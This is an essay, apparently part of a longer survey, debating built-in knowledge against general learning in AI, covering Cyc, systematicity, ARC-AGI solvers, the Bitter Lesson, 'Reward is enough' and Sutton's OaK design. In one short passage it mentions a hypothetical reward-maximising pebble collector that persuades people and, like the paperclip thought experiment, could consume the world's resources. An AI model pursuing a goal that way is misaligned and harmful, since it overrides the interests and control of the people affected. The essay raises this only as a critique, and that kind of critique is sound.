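Cyc has a rule that anyone who is eating is awake. Suppose one hospital record shows that Maria ate lunch at noon and another shows that she was under general anaesthetic from eleven until one. Cyc can apply this rule to Maria's lunch and conclude that she was awake at noon. If it also has the rule that people under general anaesthetic are not awake, it can report that one of the records must be wrong. Lenat described a working prototype that looked for this sort of contradiction in databases, such as employees hired before they were born.

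Most common-sense rules have exceptions. You usually can't see a person's heart, for example, but a surgeon can during heart surgery. Cyc therefore treats most assertions as true by default within a stated context, and when arguments for and against a conclusion conflict, it compares them. The team originally gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty, but stopped because nobody knew the real probabilities and dozens of people were inventing decimals to make one rule override another.

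Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted that after about a decade of hand-coding, the system would know enough to learn faster by reading. Another decade or so of reading would give it human breadth and depth of knowledge, after which it would have to make discoveries of its own. They estimated that the knowledge people share amounts to about a million "frames", each a bundle of facts about one concept. In one estimate, they multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames per article.

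| | Forecast in 1987 | Lenat's account in 1995 | Liu's account in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | under 1 million frames | about 1 million assertions | about 30 million assertions |
| Work | about 200 person-years | about 100 person-years | about 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | about $50 million | – | about $200 million |
| Learning mainly by reading | after about a decade | close | still not happening |

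The first row exaggerates the overrun because a frame holds several assertions, but the project still took about ten times the forecast work, and reading never took over from entering knowledge by hand. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for use. Liu found that its known commercial uses were standard ones, such as combining databases and retrieving information, and saw no sign that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage over ordinary products. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic*, Wolfram (2023), who had never managed to use Cyc, called it "a magnificent experiment" that had shown the need for more than logic.

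Cyc was an imperfect experiment. The company kept it closed, and it never ran on public benchmarks, so outsiders had little to examine. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this secrecy may be why other researchers took so little interest. A more open project might have done better. But Lenat himself made learning by reading the project's goal, with a target of ten years, and Cyc had still not reached it after forty.

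Language models did learn by reading. Kocijan and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that models tuned on puzzles like the one about the police passed 90% accuracy by 2019, though nobody had written in the facts about demonstrators. Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among vain wishes, alongside the wish for a program that could start from scratch.

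I think their argument is half right, though. They wrote that a system that knows little shouldn't "expect to learn a lot quickly", and language models don't learn quickly at first. They can pick up a word like "dax" from three examples only after training on an enormous amount of text, as Lenat's view of the fringe would predict. But he wrongly inferred that people had to supply the initial knowledge by hand. He assumed that learning from almost nothing would be too slow to be useful, and with enough text and computing power it wasn't.

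### Know-how that nobody has written down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted since the 1960s that projects like this would fail. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and in a new edition twenty years later that discussed Cyc, he argued that much of what people know doesn't consist of facts. Most adults know how far to stand from someone they are talking to, and they adjust the distance for a friend, a stranger or a noisy room. They can't state a rule for this, and Dreyfus thought there was none. A rule such as "don't stand too close" has to be interpreted, and a second rule for interpreting it would need interpreting too. He thought that in people this regress ends in skills the body acquires through practice.

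In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described a small experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at about five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. The brothers concluded that a master's fluent play doesn't depend on working through rules. The result makes conscious calculation unlikely, but the brain could still be applying rules unconsciously.

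Lenat and Feigenbaum, who defended written knowledge, agreed that experts can't list their rules in advance, but argued that experts can tell when a program has made a mistake and say what it should have done. Each correction becomes a new rule, and over time the program accumulates knowledge that its experts had never put into words. The regress also ends in a computer, because the hardware carries out an instruction without consulting another one. As for seeing and moving, Cyc only had to know enough to understand people who do these things, such as that a cyclist who hits a wall will stop.

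The method of corrections worked for narrow jobs, where a few hundred rules cover most cases, but everyday life keeps producing new ones. Cyc grew from one million assertions to thirty million without achieving fluent reading, as Dreyfus would have expected. Language models challenge both sides. They have learned a great deal of unwritten know-how about conversation and hold it in weights rather than hand-written rules, but they did so without the body that Dreyfus thought essential.

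### Where knowledge comes from, and what form it takes

People wrote Cyc's knowledge in, and it was symbolic, made up of explicit expressions and rules. A typical neural network learns its knowledge, which is distributed over many weights, none of which stands for a particular fact. Comparing the two therefore involves two questions that are easy to mistake for one, whether knowledge is written in or learned and whether it is symbolic or distributed. There are also systems that learn symbolic knowledge and systems whose distributed knowledge was written in by people.

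| | Symbolic | Distributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written in | Cyc's rule that you have to be awake to eat | A digit classifier whose 5,994 weights Claude set without fitting them to data |
| Learned | Programs that language models write to describe an unfamiliar game | The 4,192 numbers in Karpathy's model of first names |

The digit classifier comes from Toumbourou (2026), *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*. Toumbourou gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty network of a standard design and asked for code that would set every weight. The rules forbade fitting, regression and search, but allowed Claude to draw filters and templates by hand. After each attempt, Claude saw how many digits the network got right and which ones it confused, so some experience shaped the network through Claude's judgement rather than a learning rule. Claude's ability to do this was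 itself learned. The network resembled the hand-crafted image recognisers from before deep learning.

Language models wrote the game programs for ARC-AGI-3 using software from Zeng and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra does something similar in its notes. ARC Prize found that it kept a compact symbolic record of each game, listing the positions and lengths of the moving parts and what each control did. Gary Marcus, who had argued for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating. He added in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

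The Astra result bears out Marcus's view of the form knowledge should take, since symbols evidently help. But nobody gave Astra the rules of the games, so the result doesn't support writing knowledge in. Cyc's failure is evidence against writing everything down by hand, but it doesn't settle whether a thinking system has to use symbols.

### Does thought need symbols?

The best-known argument that it does comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They use an observation about people to pose a dilemma for neural networks.

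1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity. Someone who has memorised a phrase book may know one sentence and not the other, but people who speak a language aren't like that.
2. The pattern is too regular to be an accident, so a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. A symbolic system explains it easily. To represent that John loves Mary, the system puts three symbols into a structure, and the same symbols and structure let it represent that Mary loves John.
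4. Nothing about units and weights guarantees this. An engineer could build a network that represents the first thought and is unable to represent the second.
5. So a network that isn't systematic is a poor model of the mind, and one that is systematic must be a way of building a symbolic system out of network parts.

Critics have pointed out that step 4 applies to symbolic systems as well. A programmer could use a single unstructured symbol for "John loves Mary" and never provide one for "Mary loves John." Symbols explain systematicity only if we also assume that the system builds its thoughts from reusable parts. The argument also barely covers training. A network might learn systematicity from experience even if its architecture doesn't guarantee it.

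In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this by training networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included "jump" only on its own, but other verbs in many combinations. When the networks had to combine "jump" with the familiar words, as in "jump twice", they got only about 1% right. A child who knows what "twice" means could do this easily. The result looked like good evidence for Fodor and Pylyshyn's view.

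In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni kept a standard transformer but changed how it was trained. They made up a long series of miniature languages, each with its own words and rules. For each language, the network saw a few examples and then had to interpret new combinations. Memorising a word's meaning didn't help, because the meaning changed in the next language, so the network had to work out the parts and recombine them. They compared the network with 25 people who learned one such language of nonsense words and coloured circles from 14 examples. The people interpreted about 81% of the new instructions correctly, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes. GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, got 58% right at best. On the old "jump" problem, the new training reduced errors to below 1%.

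The network still failed completely when it had to produce longer sequences than it had practised, or handle some new kinds of sentence structure. In 2025 Woydt, Willig and colleagues argued that success under such narrow training was not yet human-like systematicity. Lake and Baroni had also generated the practice languages from explicit grammars, so the network's experience of language was far more orderly than a child's.

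Later systems handle combinations in much less controlled settings. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine two or more hidden rules, and Faisal reports that the best score on the competition's private puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, through symbolic reasoning and adaptation to each puzzle. Learned models also write long mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. It is hard to see how a system could do either just by looking up memorized examples.

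Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that these networks must contain a symbolic system. They may, and researchers would have to look inside them to find out. But if they do, a general learning rule built that system, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument gives no reason for people to write one in.

### AlexNot

A program can also learn symbolic rules without a neural network. Case and Danger built such a program, AlexNot, to see how much of ARC-AGI it could solve. For each puzzle, AlexNot searches for a short program that turns the "before" grids into the "after" grids.

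AlexNot prefers the program that compresses the examples best. Listing a 20×20 grid in ten colours cell by cell takes about 1,329 bits. If a 100-bit program produces the whole grid from the "before" picture, it has almost certainly captured something real about the puzzle. A program scores worse if it gets cells wrong, or if it is long because it treats every cell as a special case. AlexNot searches by a form of evolution, varying its better programs and keeping the ones that score well. It ends with a set of candidate answers weighted by plausibility.

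An unguided search would take far too long, for the reason McCarthy gave in 1959. So Case and Danger built in pattern-matchers that suggest promising pieces of program. These rest on the same basic concepts as the puzzles, such as movement, counting and sameness. People wrote in the concepts and the search procedure, and AlexNot finds each puzzle's rule. The built-in knowledge is far less than Cyc contains, but it is very closely tailored to the test.

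AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. The top three entries in the 2025 competition scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% on the private set, according to ARC Prize, at around $0.20 a puzzle. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the competition, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the gain over NVARC's 24.0% is only approximate, but AlexNot evidently solved some puzzles that NVARC couldn't.

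The same approach also rediscovered known differential equations in physics, biology and business from a few noisy measurements, which suggests that it works on more than coloured grids. Even so, AlexNot's score is far below the winning one of December 2026, and Case and Danger recommend hybrids, as Lenat did by the end of his life, rather than a return to purely symbolic AI. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed joining language models, which produce plausible answers, to a system like Cyc, which can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. Rich Sutton would expect the hand-built half of such a hybrid to matter less as computing gets cheaper.

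## Why might a general learner in a rich environment be enough?

Sutton's low expectations of hand-built knowledge come from the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he used four examples to argue that general methods able to use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. With a fixed amount of computing, researchers can improve a program mainly by adding knowledge, so most do that. But computing gets exponentially cheaper, and within a few years much faster machines are available. Programs that rely on learning, or on search (trying out many possibilities), can use the extra speed to get better results.

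| Field | What researchers built in | What won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Deep search, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human understanding, to avoid having to search | Search and learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning |
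| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Deep networks with convolution and a few other constraints |

Sutton sees the same pattern each time. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress stalls, and someone else overtakes them by scaling up search and learning. He concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering things like space, objects and other agents, rather than their own ideas about them, because the world's complexity is endless.

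The examples don't all support the case for learning equally well. Sutton notes that learning played little part in the 1997 chess victory. IBM's Deep Blue also judged positions by about 8,000 features that its engineers had designed with help from grandmasters. And convolution builds in an assumption about space by making a network treat every patch of a picture alike.

Sutton also chose his own examples, though later work on protein folding fits his view too. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 succeeded in 2020 with a good deal of geometry and biology built in, but its 2024 successor dropped much of the built-in geometry and predicted more kinds of molecule more accurately. These cases are good evidence about where engineers should put their effort within a subject. They are weaker evidence that one learner could master every subject, because in each case people chose the task, the form of the input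 and the measure of success.

On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He said they have been in conflict only in practice, because researchers attached to human knowledge tended to dismiss learning. He expects people to copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning, instead of starting each robot from scratch. The copy would start with a very rich initial state produced by learning.

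### A simple goal in a demanding world

A learner might develop planning, memory and language, even if nobody builds them in or sets tasks that call for them, because a complex enough environment would demand them. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, made this argument in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesised that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by "an agent acting ...". Reward here is a single number at each moment, and the agent maximises the total over time.

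The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel whose reward is being full. It needs perception to tell good nuts from bad ones, and motor control to handle them among leaves, soil and snow. It has to plan where to bury nuts and remember where it put them. Other squirrels steal, so it also helps to mislead them about the hiding places. Memory and deception are never rewarded directly, but the squirrel needs both to avoid hunger in that environment.

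Silver and colleagues think almost any reward would have this effect. They imagine an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually run a pebble-collecting company.

The hypothesis describes what a successful agent would be like but doesn't explain how to get one. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will in practice become intelligent. They don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton told the psychologist Stephen Hanson that reward is enough "for the problem" but "not for the solution".

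The agent doesn't have to start out blank. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. Silver and colleagues therefore expect a reward-maximising agent to have innate knowledge, from evolution or a designer, wherever its environment requires it. They expect learning to matter more in richer environments and longer lives, because an agent can't store everything it might need to know. For example, a person needs to know about polar bears and building with ice if born in the Arctic, or about lions and building with mud if born in Africa.

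### Is the hypothesis true by definition?

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat objected that Silver and colleagues' argument is circular. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the maximisation of reward. Roitblat compared them to the character in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton partly agreed when he told Hanson that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

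If intelligence just means getting reward, the hypothesis is true but uninformative. The problem gets worse if the reward is inside the agent, where nobody can measure it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that internal rewards can explain what we observe but can't be tested. For example, if a squirrel ignores a nut, we can always say it found rest more rewarding.

Noam Chomsky made a similar complaint in 1959 about the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech by past rewards. Someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" could also have said "crooked" or suggested lunch. Skinner could find a reward to explain any of these remarks afterwards, but couldn't predict which one the person would make. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) also sees radical behaviourism in the new hypothesis. Silver and colleagues reply that their agents, unlike those of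 behaviourism, can build and use internal states.

But Silver and colleagues also claim that rich environments demand particular abilities such as language and social intelligence, and this claim could be false. Bacteria live in the same world as people and have reproduced successfully for billions of years without either ability. Silver and colleagues could reply that a bacterium has far less capacity for computation and a very different body, which they count as part of the environment. That seems fair, but it means an agent needs not only a rich world but also senses, a body and a brain that make intelligence useful.

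A learner may also never find the behaviour that earns the most reward. The pebble collector might only learn to walk along the beach picking up pebbles. To discover that a company would collect more, it might have to spend months raising money and hiring people while its pebble count fell, and nothing in its experience would suggest trying this. Even if an environment rewards intelligence, whether a learner becomes intelligent depends on how it explores, and we can't settle that by definition.

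Roitblat made the related point that rewards select among available alternatives but can't create them. A mouse put in a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, started with the rules, a way of searching through moves and a representation of the board, so it couldn't have tried something outside them, such as stacking the stones in Go.

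Randomness can supply some of the missing alternatives, as mutation does in evolution, and a few basic moves combine into more strategies than anyone could list. AlphaZero found opening sequences that nobody had given it. But its designers had reduced the world to a board and a list of moves beforehand. A learner in a rich environment would have to find a useful representation of its problems itself.

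Even perfect behaviour might not show whether an agent thinks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a 2021 paper on which tasks a reward can describe, leaves open whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour. In a small world, two agents could earn the same reward, one by planning and the other by looking up responses in a table. Silver and colleagues argue that a rich world has far more possible situations than any agent could store, so a table would not be enough.

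### Can one number represent every goal?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward can produce some kinds of intelligence, but think the reward has to consist of several numbers. Silver and colleagues had pointed out that several objectives can be combined into one number by giving each a weight. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some sensible compromises. Suppose an animal can spend each day in one of three ways.

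| Plan for the day | Food | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forage in the open | 10 | 0 |
| Stay hidden | 0 | 10 |
| Forage near the burrow | 4 | 4 |

With equal weights of one half, the plans score 5, 5 and 4. Any other weights that add up to one raise one of the extreme plans above 5 and leave the compromise, foraging near the burrow, at 4. So no weighting favours the compromise, even if the animal will die without at least 3 on each score every day. A single number can still favour it if that number isn't a weighted sum. If the animal's reward each day is the lower of its two scores, the plans earn 0, 0 and 4.

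Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a single reward can represent. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles on them. A reward that depends only on the latest event can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- **Completeness.** The agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. It can't find them impossible to compare.
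- **Transitivity.** Its preferences don't go round in circles.
- **Independence.** If it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If it ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
- **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that event.

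The value u of an event t followed by a history h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r is the reward for the event and γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the event discounts whatever follows. Without the last condition a reward still exists, but calculating it may require remembering the agent's entire past.

Some reasonable goals fail these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that reward can't represent values that can't be compared, which is how some people see justice and mercy. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a set limit.

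Say an animal wants as much food as possible at an average risk of death of no more than 1%. It rejects a trip that brings 10 units of food at a 2% risk and chooses one that brings 5 units at no risk. If a coin toss decides whether it goes out, the dangerous trip averages 5 units at a 1% risk, which is within its limit, and the safe trip averages only 2.5. The animal now prefers the dangerous trip. This reversal breaks the independence condition, so its goal can't be represented as maximising the average of a single reward.

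These results limit the goals that a designer can express as rewards, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that reward is enough. Silver and colleagues' argument requires only that maximizing some reward takes intelligence, even if some goals can't be expressed as rewards. For example, a squirrel whose only goal was to stay full would still need to remember where its nuts were.

Animals seem to have many separate drives. Vamplew and colleagues note that the body uses taste, internal sensations and the concentration of the blood just to monitor salt. The brain chemical dopamine, which can look like a single master reward, signals the difference between expected and actual reward. However, Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution produced all these drives while optimising for reproduction alone, and that an artificial learner might likewise construct its own inner rewards. They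 think it more practical for engineers to design several rewards from the start. Sutton told Hanson that he would keep the single reward number as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could.

Vamplew and colleagues also worry that a pebble collector would be dangerous. It resembles the superintelligent machine in a well-known thought experiment, which uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips. This danger is a good reason not to build a pebble collector, but it doesn't suggest that the method would fail to produce intelligence.

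### One method behind many machines

Rothschild bases a different argument for general learning on how today's systems are trained. Gradient descent trains language models, image generators and game players, even though they seem to have little in common. Rothschild stresses that the hard part was finding a target to compare each system's guesses with.

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. For an image generator, engineers add random noise to a picture and train the network to predict that noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture appears.

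Games are harder because the result comes only at the end. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to develop, addresses this by using the program's later estimate as the target for its earlier one. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, and one move later at 0.7. With a step size of one tenth, it moves the earlier estimate a tenth of the way towards 0.7, from 0.5 to 0.52. Over many games, wins and losses change the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening moves.

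One learning rule can do an impressive amount, but people worked out how to turn each problem into guesses and targets. A general learner in a rich environment would have to do this for itself. Sutton doubts that animals learn from targets at all. As he said on the podcast, someone can tell you that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell you which muscles to move to say it. Rothschild replies that a brain could make its own targets, perhaps by predicting what it is about to see and comparing that with what it does see. Dopamine signals also closely resemble the errors in temporal-difference learning.

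Rothschild places three limits on the argument: the learning rule succeeds only inside carefully designed architectures, a trained system may work differently from the rule that produced it, and a shared rule is compatible with innate biases. On the last point, he mentions a proposal by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and colleagues that evolution's specialised adaptations lie mostly in perception, attention, motivation and movement, with general learning at the centre.

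Rothschild overstates the need for convolution when he writes that networks can feasibly learn to recognise images only with convolution or something like it. In 2020, Google's Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and treats them much like words, scored 88.55% on the standard ImageNet test. A large convolutional network trained on the same 300 million or so pictures scored 87.54%. Convolutional networks did better when trained only on ImageNet's own 1.3 million pictures. So convolution was a substitute for data, as the bitter lesson would suggest, although the Vision Transformer still processes every patch with the same weights.

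He also writes that deep networks don't recover Newton's laws from observations of systems that obey them. This is true of some networks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' paths well, but the force laws implied by its outputs were nonsense and changed from one sample to another.

Other networks have done better. In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning* (2022), Lemos and colleagues trained a network on thirty years of solar system data, then searched for a formula that matched what it had learned, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built some of Newton's other laws into the network. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu and colleagues got a transformer to represent Newtonian forces with much weaker hints, chiefly a limit on how far back in time it could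 look. Networks can recover the law, but so far researchers have had to point them towards the right kind of explanation.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Over about four billion years, evolution turned single cells into people through undirected mutation and selection for whatever reproduces, without anyone setting tasks or preparing data. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) takes this as proof that the reward hypothesis is scientifically valid, but warns that using reward alone to reach human-level intelligence has "some very hefty requirements".

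Evolution shows that a process with no intelligence can produce thinking systems. But it directly produced the initial state of a newborn, and a nativist can agree that blind trial and error filled that state with knowledge. So evolution is better evidence that a general process can produce thinking over billions of years than that a nearly blank learner can do so in one lifetime.

Repeating evolution on a computer would take an enormous amount of computation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra put the total at about 10⁴¹. That is about 200 trillion times Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, one of the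 largest training runs of 2025. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports that Bostrom and Carl Shulman thought it would take more than a century of Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in computing power, to provide enough computation.

Engineers might need far less than this. Evolution also produced wings and immune systems, and testing each design took an animal's lifetime. Engineers can select for intelligence directly and stop a failed experiment early.

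But engineers might also need far more computation. Shulman and Bostrom stress that anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. In a large enough universe, observers would exist whether intelligence evolves on half of all planets like Earth or on only one in a trillion, and all of them would find that it had evolved on their own planet. If the true figure is one in a trillion, engineers would have to rerun Earth's history about a trillion times on average, which would raise Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁵³.

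Evidence from other animals is less open to this objection, because people could have asked the question even if octopuses had turned out stupid. Shulman argues in slides for MIRI, an AI safety research institute, that octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved intelligence from a common ancestor something like a flatworm. That suggests their level of intelligence is relatively easy to reach from there. Human intelligence might be fairly easy to reach too, or the step from chimps or crows to humans might be extremely unlikely. The ancestor might also have already had an unusually good basic brain design, without which we wouldn't be here to ask.

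Philosophers still dispute how people should reason from their own existence, and how much the objection matters depends on the answer. On one view, your existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers, and so for the theory that intelligence evolves easily.

Hamidi and Deacon question whether evolution maximises anything like a reward. Evolution keeps whatever survives well enough, and organisms often escape competition by finding new ways to live. Nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers, for example, and grass helped make grasshoppers possible. If this constant production of variety was essential to the evolution of minds, then a single agent pursuing a fixed reward lacks something important. Silver and colleagues think that evolution does maximise reproductive success "at an abstract level", but they don't show that one agent with one reward could replace a changing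 population.

### What Silver and Sutton are trying to build

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predicted that AI systems would soon learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. Such an agent would learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years. It would act through machines and sensors as well as text, and plan by predicting the effects of its actions. Its rewards would come from measurable results, so a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of from people's opinions of its advice.

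Their best evidence was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. It helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Formal mathematics suits this method unusually well. As Sutton said on the podcast, people already know exactly what each step in a proof does, as they do with each move in Go, so the system doesn't have to learn how its world works.

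Sutton's design for an agent that would have to learn this is called OaK, short for "Options and Knowledge". Hu (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* that Sutton presented it in Shanghai in July 2026. An option is a skill with a stopping point, such as walking until you reach a door, and the knowledge is mainly about where each option leads. A household robot built on this design would work roughly as follows.

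1. It constructs features from what it observes, such as "there is something in my gripper".
2. It picks the features that seem most useful and sets itself the problem of bringing each one about.
3. By trial and error, it learns an option that solves each problem, such as a reliable way to pick up a cup.
4. It learns what using each option leads to, including how much reward it collects on the way.
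5. It plans with whole options, such as getting the cup and then going to the sink, without considering each movement of its motors.
6. It keeps whatever proves useful, drops the rest and uses what remains to construct more abstract features.

All of this would happen at the same time for as long as the robot ran. The designers would supply the procedure and the reward, and the robot would choose its own subproblems. Sutton hopes that an agent will eventually use its model of the world to answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" He told the Shanghai audience that nobody can implement OaK yet, and that AGI may be five, ten or even twenty years away.

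One missing piece is a network that can keep learning. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. In an earlier version of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th because the networks gradually lost the ability to learn. Replacing little-used units with fresh random ones, a form of Sutton and Javed's remedy, prevented this loss. But the experiment tested how well networks learn new tasks, and OaK also needs a network that doesn't forget old ones.

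The other missing piece is a way to discover good abstractions. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of its world and planned with it in board games and Atari games, so Sutton overstated the case when he said on the podcast that no system has yet done this. Khurram Javed immediately offered a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that no system has done it with abstractions it discovered itself.

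Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in the same week as the Shanghai talk. They hope to run a mind with a trillion parameters on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with today's technology, but thinks better hardware and algorithms could make it possible in five to ten years. Sutton calculates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20. They haven't built the 2,000-watt system. Javed expects early results to be worse than those of existing systems, which he thinks is why the big companies won't try this approach.

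Silver has far more money to spend. He left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reported that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Kahn reported six senior hires in September but no technical results.

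One of the six, Junhyuk Oh, had already done work at DeepMind that comes close to what *The Bitter Lesson* recommends. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues let a population of agents in many environments find their own learning rule. The rule beat human-designed ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also did well on games not used to discover it.

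## Can a learner acquire a concept it could not already express?

Sutton hopes that a robot will construct its own concepts, each more abstract than the last. A puzzle in Plato's *Meno* suggests that nobody can learn anything so new. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. If you already know the answer, you don't need to look for it, and if you don't know it, you won't recognise it when you find it.

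Plato's solution is that what we call learning is "only a process of recollection". To demonstrate this, Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and asks an uneducated slave boy for a square with twice the area. The boy doubles the side, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine. After more questions, he correctly settles on the square built on the original square's diagonal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sceptics think Socrates' questions gave the boy the answer.

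The boy could recognise the answer without remembering it, because he could check that the new square was twice as big. But to check this, he already had to understand area and doubling. He could also think of a line from corner to corner before Socrates taught him the word "diagonal". The harder question is whether he could have learned a concept that he could not build from the ones he had.

### Fodor's argument

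Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that a learner cannot acquire a concept it could not already express. That October he defended the argument at a meeting in Royaumont, near Paris, where the psychologist Jean Piaget debated Noam Chomsky. Piaget thought that children build more powerful mental structures out of weaker ones, as when repeated addition leads to multiplication. Fodor's contribution to the proceedings, published in 1980, appeared under the heading "On the Impossibility of Acquiring 'More Powerful' Structures".

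1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts it already has.
3. The correct hypothesis has the same meaning as the concept to be learned.
4. A learner that can state the correct hypothesis can therefore already express the concept, and so already has it.
5. Learning therefore never adds to what a learner can express.

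Suppose a psychologist shows you shapes and tells you which ones are "blicks", and you work out that a blick is anything small or red. You already had the concepts "small", "red" and "or". Fodor would say that you have learned which of your concepts goes with the word, which is a new belief rather than a new concept. If you had lacked one of those concepts, you could not have worked out the rule. Piattelli Palmarini (2019), in *Reflections on Piaget*, gives the example of a learner with no concept of "all". It can record any number of individual As that are Bs without ever arriving at "All As are Bs".

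The argument so far allows a small stock of innate concepts from which people build the rest. In 1981 Fodor added that most concepts with a one-word name can't be built from others, because attempts to define them fail. "To paint" doesn't mean "to cover with paint", since an exploding paint factory covers the bystanders without painting them. Prototypes don't help either, because a typical brown cow isn't a combination of a typical brown thing and a typical cow. If these concepts have no parts, people can't learn them by combining parts, so even "carburettor" must be innate, and experience merely triggers it. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) quotes Fodor's admission that he was "not convinced" himself.

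By 2008 Fodor's view of learning had become more extreme. He held that nobody can learn even the concept "green or triangular", because testing the hypothesis requires thinking of things as green or triangular. But he had softened his view of innateness, and thought people might acquire concepts through some brute process in the brain. Such concepts would be neither learned nor innate.

### Learning without hypotheses

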